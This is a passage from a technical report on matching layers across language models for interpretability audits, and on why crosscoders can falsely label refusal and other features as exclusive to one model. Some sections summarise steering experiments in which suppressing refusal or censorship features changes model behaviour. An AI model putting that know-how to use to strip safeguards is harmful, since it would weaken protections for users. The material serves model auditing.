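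An auditor can allow for early layers that match by number with a second version of the rule. If the first c layers match one to one and the rest stretch evenly, then:

```
l_B = l_A                                        for l_A ≤ c
l_B = c + (l_A − c) · (L_B − c) / (L_A − c)      for l_A > c
```

| Early layers that match one to one (c) | Match for h_16 of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | h_24 |
| 8 | h_21 |
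| 12 | h_19 |
| 16 | h_16 |

The right value of c for A and B is unknown. Their depths differ much less than those of the Llama and Mistral models, so the plain rule may be nearly right. For example, in the comparison of Pythia with Mamba, which is twice as deep, the best matches were at nearly the same relative depth, even in the early blocks.

### The match depends on the texts

The diagonal also appeared for film reviews, but it changed or vanished for other inputs. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of letters, numbers and punctuation, all the early and late layers resembled one another across models, while the middle layers did not. The early and late layers mostly grouped strings by their last few characters. This similarity could not be used to identify which layers corresponded.

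A comparison of Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version is more relevant to the audit. Both models have 42 blocks. Same-numbered layers were similar at every depth on web text, but the later layers were much less similar on IFEval, a set of prompts that tests how well a model follows instructions.

Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests during the same stage of training. A matrix built from web text could therefore have a strong diagonal but show little about where A and B represent refusal. If the late layers score poorly on harmful requests, they may still be correctly matched but changed by fine-tuning, as in the Gemma comparison. The auditor should consider this before looking for a match at another depth.

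### Engram: the same depth, seven layers apart

The strongest counterexample comes from Cheng and colleagues' comparison of Engram-27B, which has a lookup memory, with MoE-27B, a standard mixture-of-experts model. Both have 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active per token, and both trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. Engram-27B has 55 routed experts per layer instead of 72 to offset the memory's parameters. Both models have 30 blocks, so equal relative depth would match each layer with the layer of the same number.

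The memory sits at layers 2 and 15 and works in three steps:

1. It takes the last two and the last three tokens of the text and uses each sequence to look up stored vectors.
2. It compares the result with the residual stream to calculate a gate between 0 and 1, which suppresses memories that do not fit the context.
3. It adds the gated result to the residual stream, after a short convolution over nearby positions. The block's attention and experts then run as usual.

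In an example that Cheng and colleagues take from earlier research, a model processes the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". Its activation at the last word represents the country in layers 1 to 3, a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and Diana only at layer 6. A memory that matches "Princess of Wales" at layer 2 can let the model skip several blocks of this work.

Cheng and colleagues matched layers by taking a weighted average of the five most similar layers under CKA. Layer 5 of Engram, 17% of the way through the model, matched about layer 12 of the baseline, 40% of the way through. Many other Engram layers also matched deeper baseline layers.

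The averaging does not explain a shift this large, because the average would be 5 if the five most similar layers were centred on layer 5. But if many baseline layers had nearly equal scores, small differences could determine which five entered the average. Comparing two standard models trained from different random seeds would show how far the average moves when neither model has a memory.

The choice of tokens limits the result more. All the activations came from the last token of a named entity, where a memory for short phrases should help most. The shift could be much smaller at other tokens. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the memory in the trained model, the model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but 93% on C3, a reading-comprehension test. A feature for a famous person may therefore move much further than a refusal feature that depends on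 the whole request.

Both models also have four residual streams, and Cheng and colleagues do not describe how they combined the streams for this analysis. The memory has a separate gate for each stream, so its output can be strong in one stream and weak in another. Averaging the streams could therefore give a different shift from concatenating them.

### Logit-lens convergence as a depth marker

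Cheng and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies a model's final normalisation and output matrix to an earlier residual stream:

```
p_l = softmax(W_out Norm(h_l))
D_l = KL divergence between p_l and the final prediction p_L
```

Here p_l is the prediction the model would make if it stopped after block l. The divergence D_l is zero when p_l equals the final prediction, and it usually falls with depth. D_l was consistently lower in the Engram models than in the baseline, with the largest gap in the early blocks. This agrees with the CKA result that Engram models reach the baseline's later representations in earlier blocks.

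However, the lower divergence may have another cause. A memory for two- and three-token sequences resembles an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from the last few. Early Engram layers may predict the next token better from local context, without having done the computation that the baseline does by layer 12. The logit lens can't distinguish between these explanations.

An auditor can match layers in other models by finding where D_l has fallen by the same proportion in each. If D_l halves by h_18 in A and by h_30 in B, those layers are a candidate pair, whereas equal relative depth would match h_18 with h_27. The two models can have different vocabularies because D_l compares each model with its own final prediction.

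The middle of the network may be a particularly useful landmark. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that D_l began to fall at around the depth where blocks started to contribute less to the residual stream. Beyond that point, skipping a block for earlier tokens had little effect on later tokens. Most of these measurements used only ten maths problems, so an auditor should repeat them on the prompts that matter.

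The plain logit lens is unreliable in early layers because their features may use different directions from the final layer's. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the tuned lens, which adds a learned affine map for each layer, trained to bring that layer's prediction close to the final one. Even with this correction, early predictions were mostly guesses based on word frequency. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of top predictions, compared with about a third at the last layer. About 80% of those early guesses later changed.

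Convergence also depends on what the model is predicting. Gupta and colleagues found that predictions of function words and punctuation settled earlier than those of nouns and verbs. In multi-token answers, the first token settled much later than the rest. If A's sample contains more punctuation than B's, A's predictions will seem to settle at a shallower depth. The auditor should therefore run both models on the same texts and compare the same kinds of token.

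Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that models used more depth for harder maths problems or for questions with more steps. But they measured how strongly each layer affected later computation, whereas Gupta and colleagues tracked when the final answer became the top prediction.

Gupta and colleagues also found a landmark without any lens. They took the activation at the answer position of a sentiment prompt and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D after insertions at early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after insertions at late layers. The layer where the answers switched agreed well with the transition the tuned lens had indicated.

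An auditor could adapt this test to refusal by inserting an activation from a harmful request into a harmless one, layer by layer, to find where each model starts to refuse. Those two layers would be a better match for this feature than layers chosen by general convergence, because the test measures refusal itself.

### Looped models: relative depth within each loop

A looped model runs the same blocks several times, so it has two possible values of L. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls each execution of a block a "virtual layer". Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 blocks four times, so L could be 48 blocks or 192 virtual layers.

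The two ways of counting give very different matches for h_16 of A, which is halfway through the model:

| Depth counted over | Match for h_16 of A in Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|
| all 192 virtual layers | h_96, the end of the second loop |
| each loop of 48 blocks | h_24, h_72, h_120 and h_168 |

Blayney and colleagues' results support the second count. They studied the smaller Ouro 1.4B and three other looped models, measuring how widely attention spread over earlier tokens, how well probes worked at each depth, and how accurate the logit lens was. Each loop in Ouro went through a sequence of attention patterns like that of a whole Llama model. A site at the end of the second loop is therefore more like the end of an ordinary model than the middle.

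Wang and Reid (2026) reached a similar conclusion with another method in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. The Jacobian lens averages, over many prompts, how a small change at one layer affects the activation at a later one. In standard models, it has revealed a band of middle layers holding concepts that the model can put into words and researchers can steer. Wang and Reid found four such bands in Ouro-2.6B, one in each loop.

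Steering Ouro also requires several sites, because each loop tends to rebuild the original content. Wang and Reid had to maintain an intervention through all the remaining loops, so adding a refusal direction at h_16 in A corresponds to a series of changes in Ouro.

A standard activation recorder can hide repeated runs of a block, because the hook runs each time but the recorder keeps only the last result. Block 24 of Ouro-2.6B runs four times, producing h_24, h_72, h_120 and h_168. An auditor who reads that block would get only h_168, with no sign of the other three. Wang and Reid solved this by storing each run of a block as a separate entry.

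The logit lens is also harder to use as a depth marker in looped models. Ouro is trained so that the state at the end of every loop can be read directly as a prediction. Wang and Reid measured a divergence of 0.5 nats after the second loop (h_96) but 0.8 nats one block before the end of the fourth (h_191), so by this measure the model seems further along at h_96. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) also found that activations stay closer to the vocabulary in looped models than in standard ones, which could make the layers of looped models look deeper than they are.

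Other looped models run their opening blocks (the prelude) and closing blocks (the coda) once, and repeat only the middle blocks (the core). Blayney and colleagues examined a Llama model converted to this design. Its prelude and coda handled the first and last stages of the original model, and its core repeated the middle ones. For such a model, the auditor should match early layers with the prelude, middle layers with every pass through the core, and late layers with the coda.

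Huginn-0125 fits neither pattern. It has two opening blocks, a core of four blocks and two closing blocks, and the user chooses how many times the core runs. Its attention did not resemble that of any known standard model, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to its repeated normalisation of the residual stream. Probe accuracy rose over about the first ten passes through the core, so the passes are not interchangeable.

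In Huginn, a site's relative depth depends on how many passes the model runs. The halfway point comes after pass 8 with 16 passes (68 virtual layers), but after pass 4 with 8 passes (36 virtual layers). Matching by relative depth therefore picks a different site in each setting, although the fourth pass does the same thing in both.

Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026), in *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, provide a direct comparison with a standard model. Their looped model has one opening block, a core of five blocks that runs six times, and five closing blocks. That makes 36 block executions, the same as in GPT-2 Large, which they trained from scratch as the baseline. They used CKA to find the most similar baseline layer after each pass:

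| Point in the looped model | Layer by relative depth | Most similar layer by CKA |
|---|---|---|
| after the opening block | 1 | 2 |
| after pass 1 | 6 | 2 |
| after pass 2 | 11 | 11 |
| after pass 3 | 16 | 11 |
| after pass 4 | 21 | 11 |
| after pass 5 | 26 | 11 |
| after pass 6 | 31 | 11 |

Equal relative depth and CKA give the same match after the second pass. After each later pass, equal relative depth gives a deeper layer, while the best CKA match stays at layer 11. By the sixth pass, equal relative depth is 20 layers too deep. No pass strongly resembled the baseline's layers beyond 20. Hegazy and colleagues conclude that looping shortens the path of computation without reproducing the baseline's later representations. The five closing blocks may do some of the work of the baseline's later layers, but the comparison covers only the opening block and the core.

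CKA probably understates how much the later passes do. By CKA, the states before and after the first pass were almost identical (0.996), but the loss fell from 5.29 to 3.77 nats over that pass. From the second pass to the final output, the loss fell further, from 3.14 to 2.68 nats, while the best CKA match stayed at layer 11. A gate in the model also keeps most of the old state at each pass, which makes successive states look alike. Layer 11 is therefore a poor stand-in for all five later passes, even though it has the highest CKA score for each.

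### Pruned models: keep the original block numbers

Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work that removed half of a trained model's layers. This pruning had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but hurt performance on maths.

For a pruned model and its original, the auditor should match surviving blocks by their original numbers. Suppose a developer removes blocks 21 to 28 from A, leaving 24 blocks:

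| Site in the original | Relative depth gives | Original block numbers give |
|---|---|---|
| h_16 | h_12 | h_16 |
| h_20 | h_15 | h_20 |
| h_29 | h_22 | h_21 |
| h_32 | h_24 | h_24 |

The activations in the two models are identical up to h_20 because nothing before that point has changed, yet matching by relative depth pairs these layers incorrectly. After the cut, the correspondence is only approximate. The old block 29 receives h_20 instead of h_28, so its output will differ even though its weights are the same.

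If a pruned model is trained further, matching blocks by their original numbers can become less reliable, because the remaining blocks may take on functions of the removed ones. Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and training the result further. In Wolfram and Schein's test, the two models still had a significant diagonal with a band only five layers wide. This supports relative depth as a fallback when the developer has not published which blocks were removed.

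### When the rule is a fair first guess

Equal relative depth is a reasonable starting point for comparing residual streams when both models run once through a stack of distinct blocks, were trained on broadly similar text, and have no added module that supplies information early. Even then, learned layer maps have predicted one model's activations from another's more accurately than matching by relative depth.

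A and B meet these conditions. B's extra normalisation, experts and two kinds of attention each appear in at least one of Wolfram and Schein's 24 models. Gemma 2 normalises both sides of each sublayer and alternates between two kinds of attention, while Mixtral uses experts. None of these features removed the diagonal, though no model in the set combines all three.

The auditor can therefore start at h_24 and search the band from h_16 to h_32. This band includes the layers picked by all three simple rules and has 17 candidates instead of 49. If the best match is at the edge of the band, the auditor should widen the search.

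| Design of the other model | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Standard stack of similar depth | equal relative depth |
| Standard stack more than twice as deep | equal relative depth, and the same block number for early layers |
| Lookup memory in the early layers | several layers before equal relative depth, especially for names and facts |
| Whole stack repeated in loops | equal relative depth within every loop |
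| Only the middle blocks repeated | opening blocks for early layers, every pass of the core for middle layers, closing blocks for late layers |
| Blocks removed from the same original | the original block numbers |

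## What goes wrong when features are compared at sites that do not correspond?

Matching layers by relative depth pairs h_16 of model A with h_24 of model B. If the layer of B that actually corresponds to h_16 is h_28, a crosscoder trained on h_16 and h_24 can list features as exclusive to one model even though both models have them at different depths.

### How a lag makes shared features look exclusive

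A simple model gives the size of this error. Each feature appears in the residual stream after some block, stays readable for m blocks, and disappears when later blocks overwrite it. (Here m is a number of blocks, not an MLP output.) New features appear at an even rate over the depth of the model, and B forms each one s blocks later than the matching rule assumes. With depth counted in B's blocks, and both models read at depth l, the features divide by where they start in A:

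```
readable in A:        start at l − m + 1, …, l        m starting points
readable in both:     start at l − m + 1, …, l − s    m − s starting points
readable only in A:   start at l − s + 1, …, l        s starting points

share of A's features that look exclusive = s / m     (all of them if s ≥ m)
```

| Lag s | m = 8 | m = 16 | m = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 block | 12.5% | 6% | 3% |
| 2 blocks | 25% | 12.5% | 6% |
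| 4 blocks | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 7 blocks | 87.5% | 44% | 22% |

A lag of seven blocks is no extreme case, since layer 5 of Engram matched about layer 12 of its baseline.

The same share of B's features looks exclusive to B, because B still holds features that A has already overwritten. Long lists of seemingly exclusive features on both sides are therefore weak evidence that the two models differ greatly.

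The values of m are illustrative. Real features will last for different numbers of blocks, so the share that falsely looks exclusive is the average of min(m, s) divided by the average of m. If half the features last 4 blocks and half last 28, a lag of 7 blocks makes 34% look exclusive. If later blocks overwrite nothing, the share is s/l, and only the model that is ahead has features that falsely look exclusive. For MLP outputs, m is 1 because the next block does not carry them forward, so a lag of one block makes every feature look exclusive.

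### How real differences get lost

False exclusives make the real ones harder to find. Suppose A has 1,000 readable features at h_16 and B truly lacks 20 of them. With s = 2 and m = 8, another 245 features look exclusive to A, so only 20 of the 265 apparent exclusives are real.

A bad match can also merge two features with different functions. A crosscoder feature has one activation for both models, so the crosscoder pairs directions that are active on the same tokens. If A's site has a feature for recognising a harmful request and B's site, several blocks too late, has one for deciding to refuse, both will be active on harmful requests. The crosscoder may then list them as one shared feature, and an auditor could miss that one of the models recognises harmful requests without refusing them.

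Comparing features at one pair of sites can miss some differences between the models, even when the sites correspond perfectly. If a new feature in B is readable at 8 of B's 48 block outputs, it has only a one-in-six chance of being readable at a block output chosen at random.

### Mixed-up sublayers and scales

Confusing two sites within a block has an effect similar to that of a small lag. If the auditor reads A after block 16 but B between the attention and MLP of block 24, whatever B's MLP writes in that block looks exclusive to A. Comparing A's MLP output with B's residual stream is worse. The stream also contains what all earlier blocks wrote, so B appears to have many features that A lacks.

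Differences in scale can look like differences in content even when the sites match exactly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13. They scored each feature by the lengths of its two directions:

```
Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))
```

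Features with scores from 0.4 to 0.6 counted as shared, and those above 0.9 counted as chat-only. The chat model's activation vectors were longer, which shifted the whole distribution of scores towards the chat side.

By this formula, a perfectly shared feature scores 0.6 if its chat direction is 1.25 times as long as its base direction, and 0.9 if it is five times as long. The length of residual stream vectors also changes with depth, so a bad layer match can introduce a scale error.

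### What Jiralerspong and Bricken compared

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Their dedicated feature crosscoder has 131,072 features. In the main version, 5% of them (about 6,550) can encode and reconstruct only the first model's activations, another 5% only the second's, and the remaining 90% both. A feature exclusive to one model gets no training signal from the other model's error, so training doesn't push it to become shared. Because the researchers choose the number of exclusive features, that number can't measure how different the models are.

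The first test of the design used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 5% of which belonged to only one model. The design recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but usually produced more false positives. The second artificial model held the shared concepts in transformed coordinates but at the same moment as the first, so the test did not cover cases where one model represents a concept later than the other.

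For the real models, they used 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chats. They scaled each model's activations to the same median length, √((d₁ + d₂)/2), which is about 59 for widths of 2,880 and 4,096. They also dropped any activation more than twice as long as the batch median. This mattered most for Qwen, where some activations, especially on the first token, were up to ten times the median. These steps make a simple scale error unlikely, but they don't address differences in depth.

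The paper describes the Llama and Qwen sites only as "middle layers". In the other pair, layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B is at a relative depth of 50%, and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model is at 44%. If the layer numbers count from zero and refer to block outputs, the depths are 54% and 47%. Either way, the DeepSeek site is at least two blocks too early to match the relative depth of the GPT-OSS-20B site.

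A mismatch of two blocks could matter. If the proportional match is right and later blocks overwrite nothing, 2/18 (11%) of GPT-OSS's features would falsely look exclusive to it, because that model is two blocks ahead. That is about twice as many features as its reserved part of the dictionary can hold.

### Steering vectors and the exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken translated vectors for sycophancy, evil and hallucination from Llama to Qwen. For each vector, they took the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it, averaged the matching Qwen directions weighted by similarity, and rescaled the result. With the hallucination vector, both models invented Nobel Prize winners. They ran this test on the Llama–Qwen crosscoder, so it does not support the choice of layers 12 and 16 in the other pair.

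They also gave features an exclusivity score that does not depend on the crosscoder:

1. Train a stitching map between the two models' residual streams.
2. Use it to translate a feature's direction into the other model.
3. Steer each model with its own version of the direction on three open prompts, such as "Tell me something".
4. Have Claude 4.1 Opus rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

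A score of 5 means that the effect did not transfer at all. The new crosscoder's exclusive features scored 5 more often than a standard crosscoder's most one-sided features, many of which scored 1.

A feature can score high even if the other model also has it but only forms it at a later layer, because the map cannot find a matching direction at the chosen layer. Some features with a perfect score seem unlikely to be real differences, such as hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, or leap years and the Django web framework for Qwen.

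### The features they found

| Feature | Model | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment | Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model | amplifying it produces pro-government statements, suppressing it reduces censorship |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | amplifying it produces claims of US superiority, suppressing it has no clear effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | suppressing it makes the model attempt copyrighted text, mostly inaccurately; amplifying it causes needless refusals |
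| ChatGPT identity | GPT-OSS-20B | amplifying it makes the model mention ChatGPT, but only once its text has become less coherent |

All four scored 5, and steering the other model in each pair had almost no effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the ideological features from earlier work, but copyright refusal surprised them. The copyright refusal feature fits the models' behaviour, because GPT-OSS often refuses requests for copyrighted text that the DeepSeek model tries to answer.

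Most exclusive features had no such link to behaviour. Among thousands of interpretable ones, Claude flagged 251 in Qwen and 351 in Llama as worth examining. Most of the flagged features concerned general safety topics, and hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation, manipulation and jailbreaking each appeared on both exclusive lists. Yet both models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect false positives, or the same behaviour produced by different mechanisms. A lag alone doesn't explain these duplicates well, because it would make each feature readable at only one of the two sites, and the feature would then appear on only one list. But the topics are broad, and each could include several features that form at different depths.

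Results also varied between training runs of the Llama–Qwen crosscoder:

| Feature | Three seeds, 5% reserved per model | All five runs |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong's status | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan's status | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

Anthropic reports the five-run figures for the first two features in its summary. Two of those runs reserved only 1% or 3% of the dictionary for each model, so only the other three differ by seed alone.

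### What "exclusive" means here

Jiralerspong and Bricken distinguish a representation from a concept. Under this distinction, Llama may have the concept of CCP alignment even if its activations contain no linear counterpart to Qwen's direction for it.

Even this narrower claim should be limited to the layers compared, because they report only one pair of layers for each pair of models. Their results support the claim that a feature has a strong effect in one model and that they found no linear counterpart at the layer they read in the other, but don't show that the counterpart is missing at every depth. The case for a real difference is strongest for CCP alignment and copyright refusal, where the models also behave differently, and weakest for features such as hiking trails, where the only evidence is the failed match.

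### Dictionaries change with the random seed

A feature can seem to be missing from B because B's dictionary did not learn it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations from different random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in another SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With 131,000 features on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. An auditor who treated two such SAEs as two models would call 70% of the features exclusive to one model, even though both SAEs were trained at the same site in the same model.

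The share was 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M, and it generally fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Many features that appeared in only one SAE were still easy to interpret, so a feature with a clear meaning may still be missing from another SAE.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their dictionaries were smaller and they compared only decoder directions, so the two results do not conflict.

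Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable ones mattered much more to the model's predictions, while the unstable ones more often represented capitals, punctuation or word fragments. Unstable features spanned much the same subspace in every run, even though their individual directions changed. So if B's dictionary has no single match for a feature, the auditor should test whether several of B's features together reproduce it.

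If a feature has a probability p of appearing in each run, the probability that it appears in none of n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For three runs, that is 2% when p is 0.75 but 34% when p is 0.3. Adding more runs helps little with features that almost never reappear.

### Sparsity penalties create false exclusives

The crosscoder's sparsity penalty can cause the same error. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this happens with the L1 penalty, which adds up feature activations multiplied by the lengths of their directions.

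In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a weak direction to zero. Suppose that a feature has activation f and a true direction of length r in one model. The crosscoder chooses the length b that minimises:

```
(r − b)² f² + λ f b      so      b = r − λ/(2f), or 0 if that is negative
```

With f = 1 and λ = 1, a direction of length 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.5, while one of length 0.5 in the base model shrinks to 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at half strength. A small lag can cause the same error if B has written only half of a feature at the chosen site.

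In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two exclusive ones. The penalty does not discourage this:

```
one shared feature:       f · (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)
two exclusive features:   f · ‖d_A‖ + f · ‖d_B‖
```

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to detect both errors. For each model, they find the multiple β of the feature's chat direction that best explains the activations, then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They repeat this on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error to distinguish decoupling from shrinkage.

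Most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder had classed as chat-only failed this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising their size, largely avoided the problem. With this limit, splitting a feature in two uses up two of the available places. Jiralerspong and Bricken also used BatchTopK, so shrinkage is an unlikely explanation for their results. However, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs.

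To test whether the features mattered, Minder and colleagues added groups of them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap between its predictions and the chat model's own. Over the first nine response tokens they measured, the more chat-specific half of the top BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the important features. Even adding every feature closed only 59% of the gap over full responses, so a crosscoder can miss much of a real difference at a well-matched site.

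### When a feature does not transfer

A stitching map offers a more direct test, since it needs no dictionary for B. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, train a pair of affine maps between two residual streams:

```
up(h_A)   = h_A P_up + b_up           should equal h_B
down(h_B) = h_B P_down + b_down       should equal h_A
```

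The loss also penalises errors after a round trip through both maps. A steering direction v in A becomes v P_up in B, without the bias. Each partner layer was chosen by its similarity score. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m, the partner was layer 4 of Pythia-160m, whereas matching by relative depth would give layer 6.

Chen and colleagues used the maps to transfer vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in another language. The table gives the share of answers in the target language:

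| Language | 2B model, own vector | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |

A failed transfer does not prove that a feature is exclusive to one model. For Greek, both models have a direction that works, but the map does not turn one into the other. An exclusivity score based on this map would probably rate the Greek direction as highly exclusive. French had the opposite problem. The 9B model's own vector hardly worked but the one taken from the other model did, so a single failed vector is poor evidence that a model lacks a feature.

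Transfer worked better for languages that were common in the web text used to train the maps, and worse for instructions about format. Chen and colleagues suspect the second result arose because the maps were not trained on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. This matters for refusal because 40% of the chat-only features in the comparison by Minder and colleagues were active mainly on such tokens. A map for the audit should be trained on chats and harmful requests as well as web text.

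### Checking the refusal feature in A and B

Suppose a crosscoder trained on h_16 of A and h_24 of B lists refusal as exclusive to A. The auditor should first give B harmful requests. If B refuses them, it has some mechanism for refusal, and the auditor should then look for where it is and what form it takes.

The next check is to repeat the comparison at neighbouring layers of B. With m = 16, a lag of four blocks, and other causes that make 20% of features look exclusive everywhere, a standard crosscoder would give:

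| Site in B | Share of A's features that look exclusive |
|---|---|
| h_20 | 60% |
| h_24 | 40% |
| h_28 | 20% |
| h_32 | 40% |

The minimum at h_28 suggests a better match, and the remaining 20% needs another explanation. If B rarely overwrites features, the share of exclusive features will level off after h_28 instead of rising. This check does not work with a dedicated feature crosscoder, which fixes the number of exclusive features in advance. The check is practical for models of this size, since Jiralerspong and Bricken trained each crosscoder in about a day on one GPU.

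Comparing two layers within A shows how much depth alone matters. If two SAEs with different seeds share 70% of their features at h_16, while SAEs at h_16 and h_18 share 60%, then about 14% of the matches disappear over two blocks, so m is roughly 14. The SAEs at the two layers also need different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, which may make neighbouring layers look more alike than they are.

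The auditor should also retrain the crosscoder at h_24 and h_28 with at least two more seeds and check whether refusal stays on the list. Latent scaling can then test for sparsity errors, but the auditor must first pass A's direction through a stitching map because the two models use different coordinates.

The last check is causal. The auditor translates A's refusal direction to each candidate layer of B and steers with it. If that fails, the auditor should build a direction from B's own activations by subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Adding this direction should increase refusals, and removing it should reduce them. The auditor should use a random direction of the same length as a control, and test on different prompts from those used to choose the layer.

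| Check | B forms the feature later | B's dictionary missed it | Sparsity error | B has no such direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other layers of B | becomes shared at a later site | no regular pattern | may stay exclusive | stays exclusive |
| New seeds at h_24 | stays exclusive | comes and goes | often stays exclusive | stays exclusive |
| Latent scaling at h_24 | ratio near 0 | ratio well above 0 | ratio well above 0 | ratio near 0 |
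| Direction from B's own activations | works at a later site | works at h_24 | works at h_24 | fails at every site |

If refusal is shared at h_28 and B's own direction works there, the auditor should remove refusal from the list of exclusive features and recheck the others at h_28. If every check fails but B still refuses harmful requests, B probably represents refusal in a form that a single direction does not capture. The auditor can then report that the models represent refusal differently at the layers tested, but not that B lacks refusal.

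## Can a dictionary over several layers remove the choice?

A dictionary trained on many layers of both models can match a feature even if the models form it at different depths. The auditor would not have to choose between h_24 and h_28 of B in advance, because the dictionary would cover both. Lindsey and colleagues suggested this for models whose analogous layers are unknown.

### How a multi-layer crosscoder works

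Their basic crosscoder reads and reconstructs several layers of one model. With a second model added, it becomes:

```
f      = ReLU( Σ_M Σ_l W_enc^(M,l) h_l^M + b_enc )
ĥ_l^M  = W_dec^(M,l) f + b_dec^(M,l)
loss   = Σ_M Σ_l ‖h_l^M − ĥ_l^M‖²  +  λ Σ_i f_i Σ_M Σ_l ‖d_i^(M,l)‖
```

M is the model, A or B, and l is the layer. Each feature still has one activation per token, but it now has a direction at every layer of each model. The lengths of these directions across a model's layers form the feature's depth profile in that model. A refusal feature that peaks at h_16 in A and h_28 in B can therefore be one shared feature with two different profiles.

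Under this definition, a feature stays the same across layers if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction changes. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most features were strongest at one layer and weakened on either side, often gradually. The features' directions changed substantially, even across layers where the features remained strong.

A multi-layer crosscoder can also handle a computation that one model splits over several blocks. In the earlier example, block 15 of B reacts to any mention of weapons, and block 16 corrects it for questions about history. A crosscoder trained on the MLP outputs of all three blocks could represent this with two features:

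| Feature active on | A, block 10 | B, block 15 | B, block 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| requests to build a weapon | 4d | 4d | 0 |
| questions about the history of weapons | 0 | 4d | −4d |

The feature for building weapons is shared. The feature for history is correctly exclusive to B, because only B writes a refusal signal and then cancels it.

### Only one experiment has covered several layers of several models

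Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. This gave each feature a profile of 30 direction lengths, one for each layer in each model. They used nonnegative matrix factorisation to describe these profiles as sums of four typical ones. One covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the later layers. The middle layers of the smallest model had a separate profile from the middle layers of the two larger models.

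This supports a rough match between early layers and between late layers. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that larger models develop new kinds of representation in their middle layers, but they call the analysis very preliminary and had not yet examined the features responsible. Four broad profiles can't show whether h_16 matches h_24 or h_28.

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a multi-layer dictionary across two models of different depth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists four studies that used crosscoders to find features shared between models. Two follow language models through pretraining, a third, by Jiralerspong and Bricken, reads only the middle layer of each model, and the fourth is the work by Lindsey and colleagues.

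The closest recent design covers more models but only one layer of each. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four models of about a billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The dictionary kept 96.6% of the explained variance of separate SAEs. The researchers read every model at about 85% of its depth, and they describe depth as a free parameter that they fixed once and did not tune. In an earlier version of the experiment, features computed from one model explained 65.2% of the variance in another model's activations at middle depth, but 60.2% at the later depth. The performance of a shared dictionary at one layer per model therefore still depends on the choice of layer.

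### Limiting what each feature reads and writes

A basic crosscoder feature can use information from late layers to reconstruct early ones, although the model itself computes in the other direction. A weakly causal crosscoder prevents this. Each of its features reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and later ones:

```
f_l  = σ(W_enc^l h_l + b_enc^l)
ĥ_l  = Σ W_dec^(k→l) f_k + b_dec^l        over layers k ≤ l
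loss = Σ_l ‖h_l − ĥ_l‖² + sparsity penalty
```

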